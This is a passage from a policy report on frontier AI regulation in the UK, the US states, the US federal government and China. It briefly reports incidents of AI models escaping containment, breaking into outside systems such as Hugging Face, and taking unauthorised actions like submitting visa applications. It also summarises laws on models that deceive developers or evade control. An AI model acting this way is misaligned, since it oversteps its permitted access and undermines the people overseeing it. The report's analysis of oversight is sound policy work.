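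AISI could still have tested the new models as a paying customer once they were on sale, but only with the safeguards on. Any flaw it found would already have been in a product available to the public.

The administration dropped the request after 17 days, according to a Telegraph story summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government", according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). AISI's testing system, which was built on the goodwill of a few companies, now also depends on the White House.

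Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute should depend less on early access. They want it to help private testing firms become trusted suppliers and to research ways to verify developers' claims about their models. Both ideas are sensible, but the government could not use either to find out what an unreleased model can do.

### The missing bill

Before the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. The King's Speech that July mentioned "appropriate legislation" but named no bill. Ministers have since repeatedly delayed the legislation and have still not introduced a bill.

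At Labour's 2026 conference, Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the data centres and copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, thought this overstated the law. Copyright owners may sue a developer that trains on their material without a licence, but that is not a ban on training. Copyright law also does nothing about models trained in California and sold in Britain.

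By 12 October Narayan was promising to "legislate wherever necessary". The government is considering using its already planned Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to deal with serious AI incidents and near misses. The bill mainly covers essential services, data centres and managed IT providers, and requires them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. A hospital might therefore have to report an attack by an AI agent while the agent's developer had no such duty.

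A House of Commons committee asked for much more in November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British rules, including that there is no legal power to gain access to models or stop a release, and that developers have no duty to report incidents. Soon afterwards, the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, called for testing before release to become the norm.

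On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal requirement for independent testing before release (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). A week earlier, Burnham had called for international agreement that independent experts should be able to check developers' work. The government therefore wants other countries to agree to a principle it will not yet put into UK law.

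### What a law would add, and what it might cost

Testing by agreement has advantages. It is quick to set up. AISI was running tests within months, whereas the EU took more than five years to go from the first draft of the AI Act to enforcing its rules on frontier models. AISI can also build a harder test as soon as models outgrow the old one, without waiting for a change in the law. And a company may talk more openly about an unfixed flaw with a body that cannot fine it.

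Reynolds's main argument is that Britain might lose access to frontier models if it passes a law. This could mean that companies would stop selling their best models in Britain. The EU's experience makes that look unlikely, since most leading developers signed its Code and still sell there, though Britain has less bargaining power because its market is about a sixth the size. It could also mean that AISI would lose early access to models, which officials also fear, according to the Guardian. This is more plausible, because companies don't have to give early access. But AISI lost that access in September without any law, so keeping the system voluntary doesn't protect it either.

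A British law could not overrule the White House, but Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, argues that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. It could, for example, require AISI to test a model before it goes on sale. If Washington then blocked the test, the company would have to delay its British launch, and British firms would have to wait for a tool their American competitors already had. The government would have to decide whether the requirement was worth that delay. A rule about sales also would not cover a model that a company used only inside its own laboratory.

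The case for a law is stronger for acting on AISI's findings. If the institute concluded that a new model was too dangerous to release, the company could release it anyway, and ministers would have no specific power to stop it. AISI also has a reason to be tactful in public about companies, because it needs their cooperation. The November letter was blunt about the technology in general, which is easier than being blunt about a particular company's next product.

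Incident reporting would be the easiest place to start. It doesn't require access to a model before release, so Reynolds's objection hardly applies. Developers that signed the EU's Code have already promised to send such reports to the EU, and sending the UK a copy would take very little extra work.

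## Frontier AI laws in California and New York

Congress has passed no law on extreme AI risk. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, and federal reviews of new models are now voluntary. Three states have enacted their own laws: California in September 2025, New York that December and Illinois in July 2026.

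California's law matters most for now because it is the only one of the three already in force, and because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in the state.

### Who must comply with SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes later fine-tuning, according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). That much computing would cost about $140 million, ten times the cost of reaching the EU's threshold.

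Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. This spares small firms, but revenue doesn't reliably show how dangerous a developer's models are. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors and no product yet could train the world's most capable model without counting as large.

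The compute threshold can also miss capable models. Alibaba's Qwen3 probably used about a twentieth of that much compute, and California has no equivalent of the European Commission's power to designate a capable model that falls below the threshold. From January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must advise each year on whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

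### What counts as a catastrophic risk

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by the size of the harm and by how the model causes it. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
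- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Information that people can easily find elsewhere does not count, nor does lawful activity by the federal government. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage.

The second item, on cyberattacks, may not apply when a human oversees the attack, such as when a criminal group directs a model step by step as it breaks into a power company. Yet this kind of attack is more familiar than one that a model runs alone.

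### What developers must publish and report

A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it adds, how it protects unreleased weights and how it handles risks from using its models internally. The company must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of a material change, publish the new version with its reasons for the change.

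When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved. It can redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why.

Each company chooses its own thresholds, as under the EU's Code of Practice. California gives no official the job of deciding whether they are strict enough. But a company that breaks its own framework breaks the law, which makes previously voluntary promises enforceable but also gives companies a reason to promise less.

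SB 53 covers developers' internal use of their models more clearly than the EU's AI Act does. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from this use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they propose.

All frontier developers, large or small, must report a *critical safety incident* to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The definition is fairly narrow. Theft of model weights and loss of control of a model count only if they lead to death or injury. A foreign intelligence service could therefore copy the best model in California, and SB 53 would not require the company to report it. Under the EU's Code, the company would have five days to report the theft.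 SB 53 does include one kind of incident that requires no harm, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

### Whistleblowers, penalties and enforcement so far

California has no inspectors inside the companies, so it relies partly on their employees to report problems. SB 53 protects employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger or breaking the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it to report a concern.

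An employee who sues over retaliation only has to show that the disclosure contributed to it. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway. These protections are strong but cover few employees. An engineer who works on something else and happens to discover a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. For a company just over the revenue threshold, that is 0.2 percent of annual revenue, compared with the EU's cap of 3 percent. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller developer that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under that clause.

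Outsiders cannot easily judge how well incident reporting works. California's public records law exempts companies' incident reports, their internal-use summaries and reports from protected employees. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must give the governor and legislature an anonymized yearly summary of incidents. Until then, the public will usually learn of an incident only if the company or a journalist reveals it. Penalties would be easier to see, because the attorney general has to seek them in court.

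SB 53 is the milder successor to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills. According to CSIS, legislators dropped SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely, and its duties for computing providers and auditors.

### How New York's law differs

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, while California was still working on SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, only after legislators agreed to rewrite it. In her signing memo, she complained that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

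According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the original act covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million in computing costs. The amended version instead uses California's two categories of developers and its $500 million revenue threshold. Much of the New York law will be familiar to companies that already comply with SB 53.

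New York's act differs from California's mainly in supervision. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. New York's Department of Financial Services, which normally supervises banks and insurers, gets a new AI office and broad powers to write and enforce rules, so it can add detail without going back to the legislature. Large developers must also keep the state informed about who owns them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. However, the act lacks whistleblower protections like California's.

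### Illinois and the other states

Illinois became the third state with a frontier law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law largely copies California's and New York's but adds a yearly audit by an independent third party. California's legislators had put an outside-audit requirement into SB 53 and then removed it. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that New York's legislators did the same after months of industry lobbying. Much of the industry also opposed the Illinois bill, though Anthropic and OpenAI did not.

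The auditors will check whether a company follows its own framework. This should catch a company that skips a promised test, but a company with a weak framework can still pass.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 |
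| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |

No other state had joined them by late October, when AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) listed the same three states. Bills in Michigan and Massachusetts were still pending in June. Virginia considered licensing private organisations to verify developers' safety work, but its legislature chose to study the idea instead.

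### Trump's attempts to override the states

The White House has tried to stop state AI laws without waiting for Congress. Trump's order of 11 December 2025 called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of "50 discordant" state ones, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order also created the Justice Department's task force against state laws and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

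An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, made this point four days after Trump signed the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). To overturn SB 53, the task force would have to convince a judge that the state law conflicts with an existing federal law or the Constitution, for instance by interfering with trade between states.

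In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, said in a proposed policy statement that federal rules already override parts of state laws like Colorado's AI Act. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the commission had no such authority. The commission's argument would probably be harder to apply to California's SB 53, which is mostly about safety documents and incident reports.

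Lawsuits can still put pressure on a state before a judge rules. Colorado's 2024 act, which dealt with discrimination in areas such as hiring, faced suits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI. In May 2026, before any ruling, the state replaced the act with a lighter law based on notices to consumers. Colorado was already under pressure from businesses, so the suits may not have been decisive. Illinois passed its frontier AI law the same month.

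### The bills in Congress

Congress can override state law, but its members disagree about what should replace it. The ban on state AI rules that the Senate rejected in 2025 would have replaced them with almost nothing. Since then, the main House sponsors of preemption have combined it with federal safety rules.

On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have barred states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models, but let them regulate how people use and sell the products. In return, it would have written much of SB 53 into federal law, with fines of up to $1 million a day. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize"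 the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could enforce the new standards.

The line between development and use is hard to draw. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of a state law on chatbots, which would probably survive if it regulated how a company offers a chatbot to the public, but might not if it forced the company to train the model differently.

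On 23 July the two sponsors and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out duties that grow with the size of the developer. Any company that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on it and report incidents. A company that had also spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, and earned more than $50 million, would need a safety framework and a yearly audit. Because the bill counts spending as well as revenue, it would cover many of the well-funded start-ups that SB 53 treats as small.

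A company with at least $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue would also have to hire a federally licensed verifier to judge whether its safeguards were good enough. The test would be whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. No one knows how to measure either well, so much would depend on the verifier's judgment.

A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, at first for up to 45 days. SB 53 gives California no similar power.

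In exchange, this proposal would also preempt state law, barring states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. Trahan's summary names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the kind of law the clause is aimed at, although the word "new" might seem to protect existing laws.

House committees had approved 11 AI bills by mid-September, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On 19 November, Trahan proposed a different kind of preemption for the FRONTIER Act. Federal rules would set a minimum, and states could keep or pass laws that are more protective. Someone would still have to decide whether a state law counts as more protective if, for example, it required faster incident reports but no audit.

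The November elections made this version more likely to pass the House, because Democrats will control both chambers from January. They will have to reintroduce the bill, since unfinished bills lapse when the old Congress ends. Smith and colleagues (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, think the new Congress could produce a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws. Any bill also needs Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber, and his administration still wants light regulation, as Londoño (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out. The two sides could trade, because Trump wants preemption, which only Congress can give him, and many Democrats want stricter rules. But a floor would give him little of what he wants, so a deal still looks difficult.

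### One national rule or state experiments?

Obernolte supports a single rule, arguing that developers need clear requirements and should not have to follow a different law in each state. Differences between states are less of a problem for frontier models than for other uses of AI, because the three state frontier laws are so alike. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), says these laws have already created "essentially a national framework".

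A better argument for federal law is that extreme risks cross state borders. An engineered pandemic would also threaten people in the other 47 states, who had no say in California's rules. Federal agencies also have classified knowledge of weapons and hacking that a state disaster office lacks, and the federal government is better placed to decide whether to halt a model used nationwide.

Supporters of state laws reply that Congress has had years to act and has not. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the June draft would turn the states' minimum standards into a federal maximum. If a new danger appeared, states could not respond until Congress did. Three years is a long time to wait, given how quickly models are improving.

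CSIS adds that states are useful places to test rules. States have considered strict and mild versions of similar rules, and so far only the milder ones have become law. But others can learn from these tests only if they can see the results, and California keeps its incident reports secret. Illinois's compulsory audits do not begin until 2028, so if Congress overrode the state laws in 2027, it would end the test before the first audit.

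## The US federal government's 2026 orders and accord with AI companies

While Congress argued over a federal law, the White House set its own policy on extreme risk through executive orders and an accord that six companies signed. An executive order generally cannot place new duties on private companies unless Congress has given the president that power, so federal oversight of frontier models depends on companies agreeing to it.

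### From deregulation to testing

In 2025 the Trump administration treated AI safety rules mainly as an obstacle. Three days after revoking Biden's order, Trump signed his own, calling for an AI Action Plan. In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety".

The US federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan*, released in July 2025, mostly gives tasks to agencies rather than duties to companies. Its main aim is to keep the United States dominant in AI, which it treats as a matter of national security, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*. To address extreme risk, the White House wanted agencies to test frontier models for dangers such as help with hacking or with biological weapons. It also wanted federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only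 from suppliers that screen their customers, but the plan placed no comparable duty on AI developers.

CAISI was responsible for much of the testing. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it study their models before and after release. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI in June 2025, complaining that people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation.

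CAISI continued to test for cyber, biological and chemical risks. Lutnick also asked it to resist foreign rules that burden American companies and to assess foreign models, which is why it measures how far Chinese developers are behind. Like Britain's AISI, CAISI has technical staff and voluntary agreements but cannot require developers to hand over a model.

### How the June order works

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. On 2 June Trump signed an order meant to give defenders a head start when such models appear. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out this process:

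1. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, works with the Treasury and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, on a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The order gave them 60 days.
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still working on is a *covered frontier model*, meaning that its hacking ability passes a threshold in the classified test. The director of the NSA decides.
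3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners can then use the model to find and fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure before attackers get a similar tool.

The 30 days end when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If the public release came a month later, the government would have had the model for two months by then.

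All of this is voluntary for the developer. Section 3(c) bars agencies from using these provisions to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Congress could still pass a licensing law, and a later president could replace the order.

The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that a voluntary scheme can become an expected standard once most large companies take part. A developer that did not join might then look careless, particularly if someone later used its model in an attack.

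The order also sets up a clearinghouse where agencies and companies can coordinate the search for software flaws and the release of patches. It makes hacking with AI a priority for federal prosecutors. This priority is aimed at criminals and is poorly suited to the recent laboratory escapes, because the main federal hacking law punishes people who break into a computer intentionally.

### What the secret test can and cannot catch

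Because the label depends on what a model can do, the order avoids a weakness of the compute thresholds in Europe and California, which can miss capable models trained with little computing power. If its developer submitted it, an efficient model like Alibaba's Qwen3 could be covered however little computing power went into it. The drawback is that the threshold is classified. As Ropes & Gray point out, a developer may not know in advance whether its model will cross it. Outsiders cannot tell whether the threshold is sensible, or whether officials apply it evenly to companies the president likes and dislikes.

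The test also covers only hacking. A model could give real help with a biological weapon and still not be a covered frontier model if its cyber skills were modest. This gap may be smaller in practice, since the models that are best at hacking tend to be among the best at science too. But even when a model is covered, the order provides no test of its biological capabilities.

Putting the NSA in charge of a hacking test makes sense, since few organisations know more about hacking. But it may deter foreign developers. A French company might hesitate to give an unreleased model to an American intelligence agency, and a Chinese company almost certainly would. The NSA also has a conflict of interest. It breaks into foreign systems as well as protecting American ones, so it could benefit if a flaw that a new model finds goes unpatched.

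The order does not mention CAISI, the civilian body with the most experience of this work. The agencies must consult the commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST, when they design the process. But when the NSA's director decides whether a particular model is covered, the list of officials to consult includes no one from Commerce.

### The draft that Trump refused to sign

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version on 21 May, and the White House had invited AI executives, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), he rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, a venture capitalist and his former AI czar, raised concerns.

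Politico published a leaked draft the next day. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) notes that the order Trump signed 12 days after rejecting the draft was nearly identical to it. BGR found two notable differences. The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a covered model, while the final order gives it up to 30. Some in the industry had wanted 14. The draft also had agencies consult the director of NIST directly, while the final order has them go through the commerce secretary.

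Sean Cooksey, a BGR director who used to be Vance's counsel, thinks Sacks won a delay but "lost the war", because the government still sets the standard and companies still fear that the scheme will become compulsory. He seems right about the structure, but the shorter window is a real concession. It matters less for hacking tests than for other risks. OpenAI's best model took only hours on AISI's hardest cyber range, so 30 days leaves time to repeat such a test and study the results. A study of whether a model helps novices in a biology laboratory can take months.

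### A framework the public cannot read

The agencies' 60 days ran out on 1 August. By early September a framework for reviewing models existed, but the administration had not published it. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 organisations asked Trump on 9 September to do so. They ranged from the progressive Center for American Progress to the free-market Americans for Prosperity.

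The groups accepted that some details might have to stay secret, but objected that outsiders could not see even the standards or basic structure of a process that might let officials restrict public access to a model. They also worried that if only the largest AI companies know how the reviews work, smaller and open-source developers will be at a disadvantage, and the big companies will be able to influence the rules without anyone noticing. Access for "trusted partners" raises a similar problem, since a bank or software firm that gets the best model early has an advantage over one that doesn't.

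The June order includes no power to block a foreign ally's tests, so the White House went beyond it later that month with the request that led to Britain's AISI losing its early access. The episode suggests companies find it hard to refuse this White House even when its requests have no legal force.

### The White House Accord

Over the summer, the most visible danger shifted from people using AI to hack to AI models hacking on their own. Besides OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic eventually reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta disclosed an incident of its own.

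On 29 September Trump responded with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which has one page of text and one page of signatures. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and president Greg Brockman for OpenAI, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

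The name comes from an executive order Trump signed the same day, which directs federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The change adds no safety rule, but it is likely to confuse people abroad, where "superintelligence" usually means AI that far exceeds human ability.

The Accord has four layers of controls. The last column shows their first deadlines, which the six companies agreed on only in December.

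| Layer | What the company should do | First deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor a model's abilities and alignment in training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Roadmap by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal checks | Have a team check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Team in place by 31 December 2026 |
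| Outside audit | Have an independent auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 |
| Board oversight | Have an independent board committee receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and make sure the company fixes problems | Aim to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

The companies also promised to meet regularly to agree on standards. They accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

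Several of the companies already did much of this (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). OpenAI, for example, had a mechanism to keep the model that attacked Hugging Face off the internet, but the model got around it. The three outer layers may therefore be more useful than the first, because they are supposed to show whether the controls work.

The board committee addresses the risk that executives will ignore safety warnings. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report from the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A committee that hears directly from the safety staff makes such warnings harder for executives to suppress. But directors can also ignore a warning, especially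 if acting on it would delay an important product.

### An audit without an inspector

The Accord names no enforcer and sets no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Vance likewise used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

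The four layers closely resemble the way large companies check their accounts, but the law backs up the financial checks. After the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act requires companies listed on American stock exchanges to have independent audit committees. It also created a public board that inspects the firms auditing those companies, but no such body inspects AI auditors.

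The head of an assessment firm argues in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) that the Accord has a large loophole over who checks the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI audits, so it would gain from stricter rules about who may do them. The problem is still real, because an auditor has a reason to please a company that can replace it.

Auditors also need something to measure against. The Accord asks them only whether a company's controls work, so it has the same weakness as Illinois's future audits. The science is immature too. Models are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, according to Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

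A broken promise could still have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission, which is already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, can sue companies that deceive consumers. A signatory might be sued for advertising an audit it never had, but probably not for openly dropping out of the Accord.

### What has happened since the signing

On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to oversee the administration's policy. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it and that its members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, also has a leading role, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). The task force has no enforcement powers of its own over AI developers,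 though Ferguson has enforcement powers in his post at the commission.

The Force took its first action in response to an incident involving an Anthropic model. The model had submitted visa applications during a test, according to a State Department spokesman (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). By mid-October the Force had adopted a charter and told AI companies to report such incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). This wording is tougher than anything in the Accord, but no federal statute requires the reports, so a company that fails to report is more likely to anger the administration than to be fined. California, however, can sue a large developer for hiding a serious incident.

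The deadlines followed on 3 December, after the Force met the six companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that they are still voluntary and that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. But the deadlines make the Accord easier to judge, because in January anyone will be able to ask each company for the name of its auditor, and a refusal would be informative. The quality of the audit will be much harder to assess unless the companies publish the results.

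### Proposals that go further

Basu reports that Sacks presented the Accord as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called it only "a start". Amodei is one of a growing number of people in the industry who want the government to be able to slow AI development.

On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. If each generation of models speeds up work on the next, people may not have time to find out whether one is safe before it has helped create another. Today, without tools for pacing development, a government that wanted to slow its own companies would struggle to tell whether foreign ones were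 doing the same.

Amodei called for a slowdown in September, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk. In November he set out what the law should contain, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His plan has five main parts:

- compulsory risk assessments;
- testing by outsiders;
- evaluators who work inside the companies;
- a government power to block risky training;
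- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

He opposes a general pause in AI development.

The last two parts would make the biggest difference, because they apply before a model goes on sale. The June order mainly covers release, and the EU's Act may not cover tests inside a laboratory. Under Amodei's plan, officials could intervene while a company was training a model or using it for its own research. Congress would have to pass a law granting these powers, and officials would need to know enough about a training run to judge it in progress.

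In *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), Microsoft calls for mandatory government testing of frontier models before release and a discussion about whether to put the most dangerous AI capabilities off limits. Team Human, a new public campaign, demands an international agreement to slow AI down, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

### Do such rules protect incumbents?

Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to the December Axios article *AI leaders beg*, meaning that established companies are asking for rules only they can afford. He had already accused Anthropic of this in 2025. The suspicion is reasonable, because fixed compliance costs burden newcomers most, as they do under the EU's Act. A government power to block training would also be dangerous if officials favoured particular companies.

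The strength of the objection depends on who has to comply. If the rules covered only frontier models, most start-ups would never be subject to them, although a challenger would be just as it caught up. The waiting period would probably set back the leaders most, since they have the strongest models and the most to gain from using them in research. That makes it hard to see the waiting period as a way to keep rivals out, unless they also had to wait and had less money to survive the delay.

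Purely voluntary arrangements are also open to regulatory capture. The 28 organisations that wrote to Trump in September used that same phrase about his own confidential framework. Large companies can shape a secret arrangement with officials at least as easily as they can shape a public law. A published rule with a high threshold and room for court challenges would protect small developers better than a private understanding among six companies and the White House.

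### Would they hand the lead to China?

The administration's other main objection is that regulation could make the United States lose its lead. In the June order, Trump says the United States leads partly because "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Anyone who fears what an authoritarian rival would do with the most powerful AI would also consider losing that lead a safety risk.

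Most of Amodei's plan would cause little delay, because assessments and outside tests can run alongside development. The main delay would come from the waiting period. The American lead is only about four to eight months, so a wait of two to three months could use up between a quarter and three quarters of it if all American progress stopped while Chinese developers carried on. The actual loss would be smaller, because people and older models could continue the research. But the wait would apply again each time a much stronger model appeared, so even a modest loss could add up over several generations.

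That makes the case for the United States waiting alone fairly weak if its lead is short and Chinese developers are likely to use the technology recklessly. The case is stronger if the first company to automate its research might lose control of the result, because an American lead would not protect anyone from that. The case for waiting would also be stronger if China accepted a similar wait and each side could verify that the other was complying, which is why the employees asked for an international effort rather than an American rule.

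## China's compulsory model filing and its frameworks for extreme risk

China already requires a government check before an AI model reaches the public, something Microsoft is asking for in the United States. But the check mostly covers political content and hardly touches weapons, hacking or loss of control. Chinese authorities address those dangers in separate documents that no company has to follow. Foreign observers often mix up the two and conclude either that Beijing licenses models for catastrophic risk or that it cares only about censorship.

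### How a provider files a model

The duty to file comes from the 2023 measures on generative AI, which cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Under Article 17, a provider must pass a security assessment and file its service if the service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Regulators read this broadly, so in practice it takes in nearly every public chatbot. The process has four steps:

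1. The provider checks its training data and the model's answers against a national standard, or hires a firm to do it, and writes a security assessment.
2. It sends the assessment to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), along with its user agreement, its instructions for data labellers, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
3. The provincial office reads the documents, tries out the model through a test account and passes the case to Beijing.
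4. The national office reviews the case, may test the model again, and issues a filing number that the provider has to display.

This usually takes months. In 2024 an employee of one AI company told the Financial Times that officials had carried out the audit in the company's conference room.

A provider cannot lawfully launch a generative AI service without a filing number, so the filing works much like a licence, even though the Chinese word for it, *bei'an*, suggests only handing in paperwork. Asia Society Center for China Analysis' *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes it as the primary clearance mechanism for such services. China also has an older, simpler filing for algorithms, in which a company explains what its algorithm does and which data it uses. A company that builds an app on someone else's filed model only needs to register the app with the local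 office.

The CAC counted 302 generative AI services filed by the end of 2024 and more than 700 by the end of 2025. Most are far less capable than frontier models. Many are specialised models for hospitals, banks or local governments, and a large developer can have several entries.

Regulators can order a provider to suspend a service, and local offices have taken action against companies that launched without filing, as the University of Turku overview notes. The 2023 measures refer to the penalties in China's cybersecurity, data and privacy laws rather than setting fines of their own.

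### What the tests cover

The standard for the assessment began as a technical document in February 2024 and later became a national standard, GB/T 45654, which took effect in November 2025. The "T" means it is recommended, but companies treat it as compulsory because officials use it to judge filings. It lists 31 risks in five groups.

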